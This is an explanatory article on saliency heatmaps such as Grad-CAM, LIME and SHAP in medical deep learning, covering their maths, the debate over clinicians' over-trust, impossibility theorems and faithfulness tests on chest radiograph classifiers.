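# Saliency maps and clinicians' over-trust in medical deep learning

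## What a saliency map is and why it is shown to clinicians

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, is an overlay on an image that marks the regions which, by some calculation, contributed most to a model's output. In medicine, the image may be a radiograph, a CT scan or a photograph of the retina. The model is usually a deep neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that developers set by running it on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The output is often just a label with a percentage. The map gives the clinician something else to look at, but it can highlight the right organ even when the output is wrong.

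Suppose a doctor opens a chest radiograph and sees "pneumonia, 91%" beside it and a red patch over the lower part of the right lung. Systems of this kind go back at least to *CheXNet* (2017), which described a 121-layer network that takes in a chest radiograph and outputs a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap. The heatmap shows only location and intensity, so the patch would look the same if a monitoring lead lying across the lung had raised the score. The patch therefore doesn't establish that the network detected an infiltrate or that the 91% deserves belief, although the doctor is tempted to draw both conclusions because pneumonia often appears in that area.

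### From the image to the score

An image classifier is a program that scores an image for each label on a fixed list. Many classifiers of radiographs are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and record how well the pixels match each filter at each position. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values (activations) that are high where the filter's pattern is present. Later layers apply new filters to the previous layer's feature maps, detecting larger and more complex patterns on smaller grids. Training determines these patterns, and they may not correspond to anything a radiologist has a name for.

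In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on chest radiographs. The network turns an image of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells each. It averages each feature map down to one number, multiplies each average by a weight that it learned for the label in question, and adds up the products plus a constant, the bias, to get the class score. An S-shaped function then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 1.0 becomes 73%, and a score of about 2.3 becomes the 91% on the doctor's screen.

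The software also needs a threshold above which it flags pneumonia. Developers choose it using images kept out of training, balancing missed cases against false alarms. Because most findings are rare, Chapagai and colleagues weighted positive examples up to eight times as heavily as negative ones during training. This common remedy tends to push outputs above the true frequencies, so an output of "91%" does not necessarily mean that 91 of 100 such patients have pneumonia.

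### Grad-CAM

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) saw that a network with this kind of ending can do the averaging last, after multiplying each feature map by its weight and adding the maps together cell by cell. Before averaging, the sum is a grid with one number per cell, called the class activation map, which shows how much each part of the image raised or lowered the score. The method works only if a single weighted sum follows the averaging in the original network. Many networks end differently, and their developers would have to replace the last layers and retrain them to use it.

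Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, removed that restriction and has become the most used way of making a heatmap for an image classifier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtain the weights from gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the score changes when one activation rises slightly. The program runs the image through the network and takes the score *y* for the chosen label *c*, before the S-shaped function. It then works backwards to find the gradient of that score for every cell (*i*, *j*) of every feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* in the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradients over the *Z* cells of each map:

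$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The average α tells how strongly feature map *k* pushes the score up or down. The program multiplies each feature map by its α, adds the results, and sets every negative cell to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, the method stretches the small grid to the size of the image, smooths it, turns the numbers into colours and lays them over the radiograph.

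Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU step to keep only the regions that raise the score, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this choice on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with a box that a person had drawn. The box was wrong in 59.65% of cases with ReLU and 74.98% without it. This test measures localization, meaning how well the marked region matches a person's outline of the object. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the region that lowers the score for "dog" is often the cat, which a box around the dog should leave out. But in a radiograph, the region that lowers the score for "pneumonia" may be a reason to doubt that diagnosis.

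### A worked example

In a simple example, a network has only two feature maps, A and B, each a 2 by 2 grid. Map A is 4 at top left and 0 elsewhere. Map B is 2 in both bottom cells and 0 elsewhere. The weights for pneumonia are 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the bias is 0. Each map averages 1, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the screen would show as 73%.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
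|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Full map (1.5 × A − 0.5 × B) | 6 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| After negatives become zero | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cells of the full map add up to 4, which is the number of cells times the score. This holds in general for networks that end in averaging and one weighted sum, since the program adds the same products in a different order:

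$$\text{sum of the full map} = \text{number of cells} \times (\text{score} - \text{bias})$$

Zhou and colleagues summed each feature map, whereas later networks average it, so in their version the map sums to the score itself. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map spatially rearranges evidence already in the score and is not an independent measurement of the decision. The map for an incorrect 91% score has the same total as the map for a correct 91% score. The map does add location, which the score does not contain. In networks with several layers after the last feature maps, the equation relating the map to the score no longer holds exactly, and the Grad-CAM weights are an approximation that is accurate only for images close to the one being explained.

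Grad-CAM's averaged gradients are 1.5/4 and −0.5/4, so each value in its map is a quarter of the value in the full map. This factor disappears when the program scales the colours. ReLU then sets the negative values in the bottom row to zero, so the doctor sees only one red square, at top left. The bottom cells lowered the score from 1.5 to 1.0, but they look as blank as the top right cell, which had no effect on it.

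The loss can be worse. If map B rises from 2 to 10 in both bottom cells, its average becomes 5, the score falls to 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.0, and the probability drops to 27%. The picture still shows one red square at top left, at full intensity. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that count against a label. In this example, it would highlight the bottom row. Viewing software that displays only the ordinary map leaves this evidence out.

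Before smoothing, real maps are nearly as blocky as the toy one. If a 10-by-10 grid covers a 320-pixel radiograph, each cell is 32 pixels across, or 3.5 cm on a film 35 cm wide. The networks in the Grad-CAM paper had finer grids, 14 by 14, but the maps still failed to mark bicycles in a photograph, probably because the frames were too thin. The soft contour around a red patch comes from interpolation between cells. Each cell's value also depends on a wider area of the image than the cell covers, so the edge of the patch is not a reliable guide to the edge of an infiltrate.

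### Gradient maps, LIME and SHAP

The plain gradient map is older than Grad-CAM. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each input pixel and displayed its absolute value. The resulting map has the same resolution as the image but is often noisy. It highlights the pixels where a small change would most raise or lower the score, which are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns the input no importance, even though the output is 1 rather than 0 entirely because of the input.

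Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image. The pixels' credits then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. The formula multiplies each pixel's summed gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit regardless of its role. This is awkward for radiographs, because air outside a collapsed lung appears dark.

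LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients or access to the network's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random subsets of the patches, and record the network's output for each altered copy. They then fit a simple weighted sum to these outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, to see which patches raised or lowered the output. The method can only explain an output in terms of which patches are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues mention that it can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no single patch carries the sepia. LIME would also fail to show that a classifier was responding to the overall exposure of a radiograph.

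SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a base value, the output expected when nothing about the image is known, then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in output. The credits depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that split an output into a sum of credits, only this one satisfies three conditions: the credits add up to the output, an absent feature gets none, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME would produce the same credits if it weighted the altered copies in a particular way, which differs from its usual weighting. The exact sum has far too many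 terms to compute for an image, so programs estimate it from samples.

People can still disagree about what "contributed" should mean after a method is proved to be the only one that meets chosen conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Two heatmaps of the same radiograph can therefore differ even if neither program has a fault.

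### Plausibility, faithfulness and trust

All of these are post hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that was not built to be understood. In an interpretable model, a person can read and check the steps that lead to the output. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For images, researchers have built interpretable networks that compare parts of a scan with stored examples, and others that first predict named findings and then derive the diagnosis from them.

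A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so one can judge both its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a human expert, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. This distinction became standard through work on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

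*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, applies the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to heatmaps. Some networks detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training data but is not the disease. A heatmap that marks the drain is implausible but faithful, and it is useful to the doctor because it exposes the shortcut. If a heatmap marks the diseased area but reflects little of what the network learned, it is plausible but unfaithful, and the doctor cannot tell it from a good one by looking at it.

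The two words do not quite cover one further gap. In the worked example, the full map accounts exactly for the last step of the calculation but does not show what feature map A responds to, which could be consolidated lung or a drain crossing it. In *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for images, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) list among the limits of saliency maps that they mark regions of pixels without indicating which concept the model has learned. They add that blurred maps invite over-interpretation.

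Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is, either in general or for the case at hand. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and the two do not always match. Doctors over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. A radiologist who over-trusts a program may still overrule it because the film is clear, and a tired radiologist may accept its output without trusting it much. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own examination of the evidence.

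Early evidence in favour of heatmaps came from Selvaraju and colleagues, who showed 54 online workers pairs of maps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with an older gradient method. The study measured laypeople's trust in a model, using everyday photographs. Both networks had labelled every image correctly, so it did not test whether anyone would notice a wrong prediction.

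### How the maps came into clinical software

Demand for saliency maps first arose from discomfort with acting on a bare number. The 2026 radiology review compares this to acting on a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, opacity can put clinicians off a useful tool or lead them to overtrust it. The heatmap was supposed to help by letting physicians see whether the areas that influenced the model are the ones they would examine. Developers of the methods had doctors in mind from early on. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that a map could show a doctor which part of an image led to a recommendation, and so help the doctor compensate for a model's weaknesses. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. The explanation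 lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor decides whether to believe the diagnosis. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap gives much less information than that list, since it names no symptoms and omits any evidence against the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM needs little computation, only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward one. Integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations, and in 2016 LIME needed around ten minutes for a single image on a large network. Grad-CAM also leaves the trained network unchanged, so a company can add it to a classifier it has already tested without altering the outputs. The older class activation map required new final layers, and in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues the rebuilt network mislabelled 33.40% of test photographs, compared with 30.38% for the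 original.

A heatmap also does not require anyone to outline the disease on the training images. Simonyan and colleagues stressed this advantage in 2013, and it matters a great deal in radiology, where far more images have labels than outlines. The NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, which Chapagai and colleagues used for training, holds 112,120 radiographs with labels that software extracted from the written reports. They set aside 21,834 of these radiographs for testing, and radiologists had drawn boxes around findings on 171 of those.

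## Arguments over whether a heatmap can justify trust in one prediction

A doctor who believes a prediction of "pneumonia, 91%" because the heatmap's red patch lies over the lung assumes that the patch reflects the network's computation and that, if the location is right, the reason for the prediction is right too. Critics dispute both assumptions. Most of them think the doctor's trust should rest on tests of the model in many patients. Defenders of explanations also want those tests but doubt that they are enough.

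### From the right place to the right reason

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about an individual patient. They point out that a heatmap shows only a location, which may contain both a sign of disease and something irrelevant. A viewer who concludes that the network used the sign of disease is assuming so, and the map cannot assure the viewer that the network had a sound basis for this prediction.

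*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* calls this the interpretability gap and gives the example of a program that diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the program used it, which is a form of confirmation bias. The same region may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's skin mark, either of which the program could have used as a shortcut. If the region contains nothing relevant, the dermatologist cannot tell what the diagnosis is based on.

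*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so maps for different labels can coincide, and this could happen even in a model that is always wrong. Rudin objects to showing only the map for the correct label, because that hides the problem. A radiologist could ask for the maps for "pneumonia" and "collapsed lung" side by side, and if they match, neither is a reason to prefer one diagnosis over the other.

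A well-placed map does not prove a prediction right, but it could make the prediction more likely to be right, depending on how often wrong predictions also come with well-placed maps. In a hypothetical example, a network flags pneumonia in 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. The map falls on a plausible area in 72 of the 80 correct cases and in 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Among patients with a plausible map, the network is then right in 72 of 88, or 82%, which is barely higher than the 80% for all flagged patients, so the map gives the doctor almost no information. If only 4 of the wrong cases had a plausible map, the figure would be 72 of 76, or 95%. We cannot work out from principle alone which situation a given hospital is in.

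In the most detailed reply, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) concede much of this for images, agreeing that a pixel has no meaning by itself. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognized the kidney or something else in the same place. They argue that health records are different because each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible, or notice that the program has treated a worrying lab result as harmless. This fairly limits the critics' argument, but it supports explanations of health records rather than image heatmaps.

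### Whether every explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin also argues against any explanation that is separate from the model. If the explanation matched the model's computation perfectly, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and because users cannot tell which cases those are, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

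The argument applies best when the explanation is a second model built to reproduce the first model's outputs, as LIME does near a single image. A Grad-CAM map makes no predictions that could differ from the network's. It leaves out information, but what it does show can still be accurate, as the full map in the earlier worked example was for the last step of the calculation. The husky and flute example is therefore a more serious problem for heatmaps than the claim that every explanation must be wrong.

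The step from "wrong a tenth of the time" to "cannot be trusted" is also too strong, because it would rule out laboratory tests that doctors act on even though they err at least that often. Doctors can use these tests because someone has compared them with a reference standard, so they know roughly how often the tests mislead and in which patients. Heatmaps usually lack that standard. Cinà and colleagues themselves accept that explanations have no obvious ground truth, and they call for more work on how to test them. The unknown error rate undermines trust in heatmaps, and this objection does not depend on Rudin's logical point.

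Even an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions may misdescribe how the model makes them, as Rudin shows with an example from criminal justice. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in American data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions accurately even though the model never uses race. Similarly, in radiology, an explanation that credited signs of severe illness might closely match the predictions of a network that had only learned to recognize films taken at the bedside, since the sickest patients tend to have those. Rudin would rather call such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations. She proposes barring black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, a proposal that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021)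 restates.

Cinà and colleagues answer that every technology has failure modes, and that people can use a fallible tool well if they know how it fails. They point out that researchers often misread p-values, yet nobody thinks this is reason enough to abandon significance testing. The comparison is only partly convincing. A p-value has an exact definition, so a statistician can explain a researcher's mistake. To train a radiologist to read heatmaps properly, someone must know what a proper reading is, and for a given network and method that may not be known.

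### Ersatz understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) focus more on how an explanation affects its reader. A post hoc explanation offers a rationale that may not be the actual reason for the output, or even be causally related to it. Nobody can guarantee that the explanation for the next patient will be understandable. Readers still feel that they understand the model better, a feeling Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

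Critics expect several kinds of harm from using heatmaps to justify trust in a single prediction. People interpret explanations to suit their prior beliefs, and a simple rationale can make them overconfident. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation that even an expert could not justify. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on the explanation may be misled about the cause, particularly if the product chains together several networks, each with its own partial explanation.

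One premise of Babic and colleagues' argument is too broad for heatmaps. They describe explanation as fitting a second, simpler algorithm to the black box's predictions, and mention heatmaps only as another possibility. Grad-CAM computes its map from the network's own activations and gradients, so the map has some causal relation to the score, even though it does not show what those activations respond to. A heatmap can still make people feel they understand a prediction better than they do. Babic and colleagues give reasons to expect this in trained clinicians but report no experiment of their own.

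Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be valuable without replicating the model's exact reasoning. It can improve what they call functional understanding, which is roughly a grasp of how the system behaves rather than how it works inside. They add that explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify decisions that draw on AI. Reader experiments can test the claim about accuracy. Someone could plausibly gain functional understanding by studying a system's maps over hundreds of cases with known diagnoses and learning, for example, that it tends to go wrong when the map highlights the heart border. But one patient's map reveals very little about how the system behaves, and pointing to its red patch is a good justification for a decision only if the clinician interprets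 the patch correctly.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Examples like the husky leave open the possibility that a better method would fix the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot show what a model would do if a feature changed a little, although users often consult them for this. A user might want to know, for instance, whether a watermark on a radiograph affects the predicted probability of disease. The paper treats the reading of an explanation like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the chance of flagging the watermark when the model uses it, and its specificity is the chance of not flagging it when the model does not.

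The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. There are also two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the image and to follow simple bent lines elsewhere, and neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Under these conditions, for any rule that uses only the feature's credit,

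$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves the same. Both quantities are guarantees that must hold for every model in the family. So if a rule raises the alarm at least 80% of the time for every model that uses the watermark, it also does so for some model that ignores the watermark.

An example with a single pixel shows why. The pixel has the value 2 and the baseline is 0. Because the pixel is the only feature, completeness alone requires its credit to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. In the four models below, the output changes linearly between the listed values and continues in the same direction beyond 2.

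| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Credit | Effect of raising the pixel slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

Models A, B and C receive the same credit for the pixel but respond to a small change in it in three different ways. Model D receives no credit, although a small change in the pixel alters its output. Model A is the flat-topped function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticize plain gradients, which give it zero. Their criticism is sound if the user wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0. The credits in the table correctly explain that, but they don't show what a small change would do. The plain gradient shows this correctly for all four models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for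 this purpose as long as the change is small enough.

The proof does not cover Grad-CAM, which uses no baseline and discards negative values, so its map is not complete in the required sense. The proof also concerns every model in a flexible family, but training produces only some of them, and the methods might work better on those. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on three standard sets of tiny images, showing digits, clothing and everyday objects. They changed single pixels and recorded whether each method had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, as were the simpler methods (plain gradients, a smoothed variant and LIME). On tabular data such as credit applications, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The tabular result also bears on Cinà and colleagues' defence of explanations for health records. The name "glucose"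 has a clear meaning, but a positive credit for it doesn't establish that a higher glucose would raise the predicted risk.

A radiologist rarely cares about single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, but their image experiments tested only individual pixels, so the near-chance results do not apply directly to a drain or a patch of lung. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning credit to features separately fails even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and gives a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups. The grouped approach is attractive for radiographs because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

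Users can also get around the theorem without an attribution method by changing a feature and running the model again to see whether the feature matters. For a watermark of 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on it over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. Babic and colleagues suggest that users in the clinic could similarly request outputs for altered inputs. A doctor who suspects that the model is relying on the monitoring lead could have the software paint it out and see whether the 91% changes. The edited film must still look like a film, or the network may react to the editing.

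### Drugs without a known mechanism

If a heatmap cannot justify a doctor's trust, that trust needs another basis, and Ghassemi and colleagues propose rigorous internal and external validation. External validation means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Defenders of this position usually compare a network with a drug, which doctors can prescribe on evidence that it works without knowing how. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

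Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. High-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplant for advanced breast cancer had a similar history. In both cases, confidence in a convincing explanation delayed the trials that would have protected patients. The argument is that if medicine's own theories can mislead in this way, a plausible account of a network's output is a weaker ground for trust than a measured error rate. Babic and colleagues add that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe and rely instead on the regulator's approval and the scrutiny of other experts, and that they could rely on a validated model in the same way.

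Cinà and colleagues think it is misguided to compare AI to drugs that doctors prescribe without understanding their mechanism. Some medical tools already require knowledge of how they work: only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. Doctors would also do better to understand the drugs they prescribe. Cinà and colleagues think that AI needs closer oversight than most other interventions, because a model can become unreliable when its input data change (as when a hospital buys a new scanner), can rely on spurious correlations and can treat subgroups of patients unfairly.

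They also reject the choice between validation and explanation, since a developer can do both. They suggest using explanations to rule out implausible models before a trial begins, because trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary patients. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.) This is a sensible use, but the mastectomy story shows its risk, which is that a model whose maps look right for the wrong reasons would also be judged plausible.

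In a well-known case, a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rating, so only someone who saw how the model used asthma could object that sending those patients home would be dangerous. A defender of validation can answer that the model correctly predicted what happens under usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it on. Both points seem right, but the person who noticed the problem could read the word "asthma", and a heatmap does not name what the model is using.

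Validation cannot certify a single output either, a limit its defenders tend to mention less. It yields an error rate for a group, and the 91% patient may belong to a subgroup in which the model does badly. Still, it gives the doctor a measured error rate to start from, which a heatmap alone does not. The drug comparison also assumes that someone has done the trials. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) accepts that explanations may be called for when a system has not yet proved itself in practice, but warns that they cannot guarantee that it meets its requirements.

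### Debugging, contesting and learning

Explanations are much less disputed when they are used to study or improve a system rather than to justify trust in one prediction. Babic and colleagues do not extend their criticism to researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses or improve a system. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems to catch their flaws and biases. A developer who sees the heatmap highlight chest drains in 30 films out of 100 can remove the drains from the images and measure how the scores change, losing only an afternoon if the map was misleading.

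Contesting an output is closer to clinical practice. Cinà and colleagues want individual users to notice and report odd explanations, so that a fault in one case can reveal a fault in the system. A radiologist who sees that the heatmap highlights a monitoring lead has a reason to look again, and perhaps to complain to the vendor. But a heatmap that highlights the lung gives little reason to stop looking. And if the map is unfaithful, the radiologist may reject a correct diagnosis because of a lead that the network ignored.

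### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics and defenders of heatmaps often fail to address each other's arguments because they conflate three claims: that heatmaps are useless, that they cannot justify trust in one prediction, and that they cause misplaced trust.

Hardly any critics in this debate hold that heatmaps are useless for every purpose. A single good counterexample would refute that claim. To look for one, a study could give two groups of developers the same faulty models, provide heatmaps to only one group, and count the faults each group finds. To support the claim, researchers would have to find no benefit across many methods, tasks and kinds of user.

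The claim that a heatmap cannot justify trust in one prediction depends on whether the map contains information about that prediction's correctness. To test this, researchers would need to compare a model's heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions with similar scores, preferably in patients from a new hospital. The scores need to be similar because the map may add no information beyond the score. If the maps do not differ in any way that a reader could use, the claim holds for that model and heatmap method. The impossibility theorems support the claim for some methods and one type of question, but they cannot settle it for Grad-CAM.

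Only an experiment can show whether heatmaps cause misplaced trust, because trust is a matter of human behaviour and cannot be established by a theorem about networks. The experiment should randomly assign clinicians to see the same advice with or without a heatmap, make some of the advice wrong, and record both how reliable they think the system is and how often they follow its errors. The result could go either way whatever the maps contain, since clinicians might ignore an uninformative map without any harm resulting, or give an informative one too much weight.

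## Technical tests of whether heatmaps reflect the model

A heatmap can help a doctor judge a prediction only if it reflects what the network computed. Since 2018, researchers have developed several tests of this, most of which need no clinician. The tests measure different properties, so a method that does well on one can fail another. XRAI, a variant of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of single pixels, located disease on chest radiographs better than seven other methods. But it failed a test in which researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Its maps changed too little, which suggests that they depended more on the image than on what the network had learned.

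### Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a test of how well seven saliency methods localized findings compared with human experts. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* summarizes the study. The team trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs, and tested them on 668 radiographs from 500 other patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

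Saporta and colleagues used two measures. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that both outlines share by the area that at least one of them covers, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is how often the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the reference outline. It ignores the size and shape of the marked region.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its IoU was on average 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The gap varied widely by finding. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, its IoU was more than twice the radiologists', perhaps because the radiologists disagreed about where such a region ends. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists'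 for any of the ten findings.

Results were worst for small findings and for long or irregularly shaped ones, as expected with a coarse grid. On the 10-by-10 grid described earlier, one cell covers about 12 square centimetres of a 35 cm film. Before smoothing, a map that highlighted only the cell containing a 2 by 2 cm nodule would have an IoU of 4/12, or 0.33.

A low score is hard to interpret because either the network or the heatmap method could be responsible. The networks in the study recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well. Their AUROC was 0.97, meaning they scored a random image with a device above a random image without one 97% of the time. But the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The networks may have used something other than the device, in which case the map could be accurate, or Grad-CAM may be too coarse for thin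 tubes. Saporta and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish these explanations and warn against rejecting a sound network because of a poor map.

A high score has a similar problem, because the outlined region may contain a shortcut as well as the disease. The main comparison covered only radiographs on which the reference radiologists had outlined the finding, so it left out false alarms and could not show whether the map for an incorrect "pneumonia" differs from the map for a correct one. Across the whole test set, overlap tended to be better when the networks were more confident, but the correlation was weak, at 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank.

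Developers sometimes interpret their own localization results generously. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* presents its Grad-CAM maps as "compelling evidence" that the model learned real disease patterns, but reports a mean IoU of 0.08 between the maps and experts' outlines. Such a low overlap gives very little support to the claim that the model avoided relying on artifacts, though it doesn't prove that the model relied on them.

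### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether a heatmap depends on the network's training. Their model randomization test compares the heatmap a trained network produces for an image with the one it produces for the same image after researchers replace its weights with random numbers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes how researchers can also randomize the weights layer by layer, either by drawing new random values or by shuffling the trained ones. The comparison uses measures of image similarity instead of the viewer's impression.

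A network's weights hold everything it learned from its training images. If a heatmap looks the same after someone randomizes the weights, it must come from the image and the network's architecture, which did not change. Such a map cannot show which features the trained network learned to use, however well it matches the anatomy.

A companion test trains a second network in the same way but with shuffled labels, so that "pneumonia" no longer corresponds to any particular appearance. This network cannot learn what the disease looks like, so its maps should differ from the original network's. If they don't, the saliency method is not showing the link between image and diagnosis that the original network learned.

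Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network. Its heatmaps and those of its variants barely changed under either kind of scrambling. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture and needs no training. An edge detector would make an attractive heatmap of a chest radiograph because ribs, heart border and diaphragm all have edges. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging a heatmap only by eye can be misleading.

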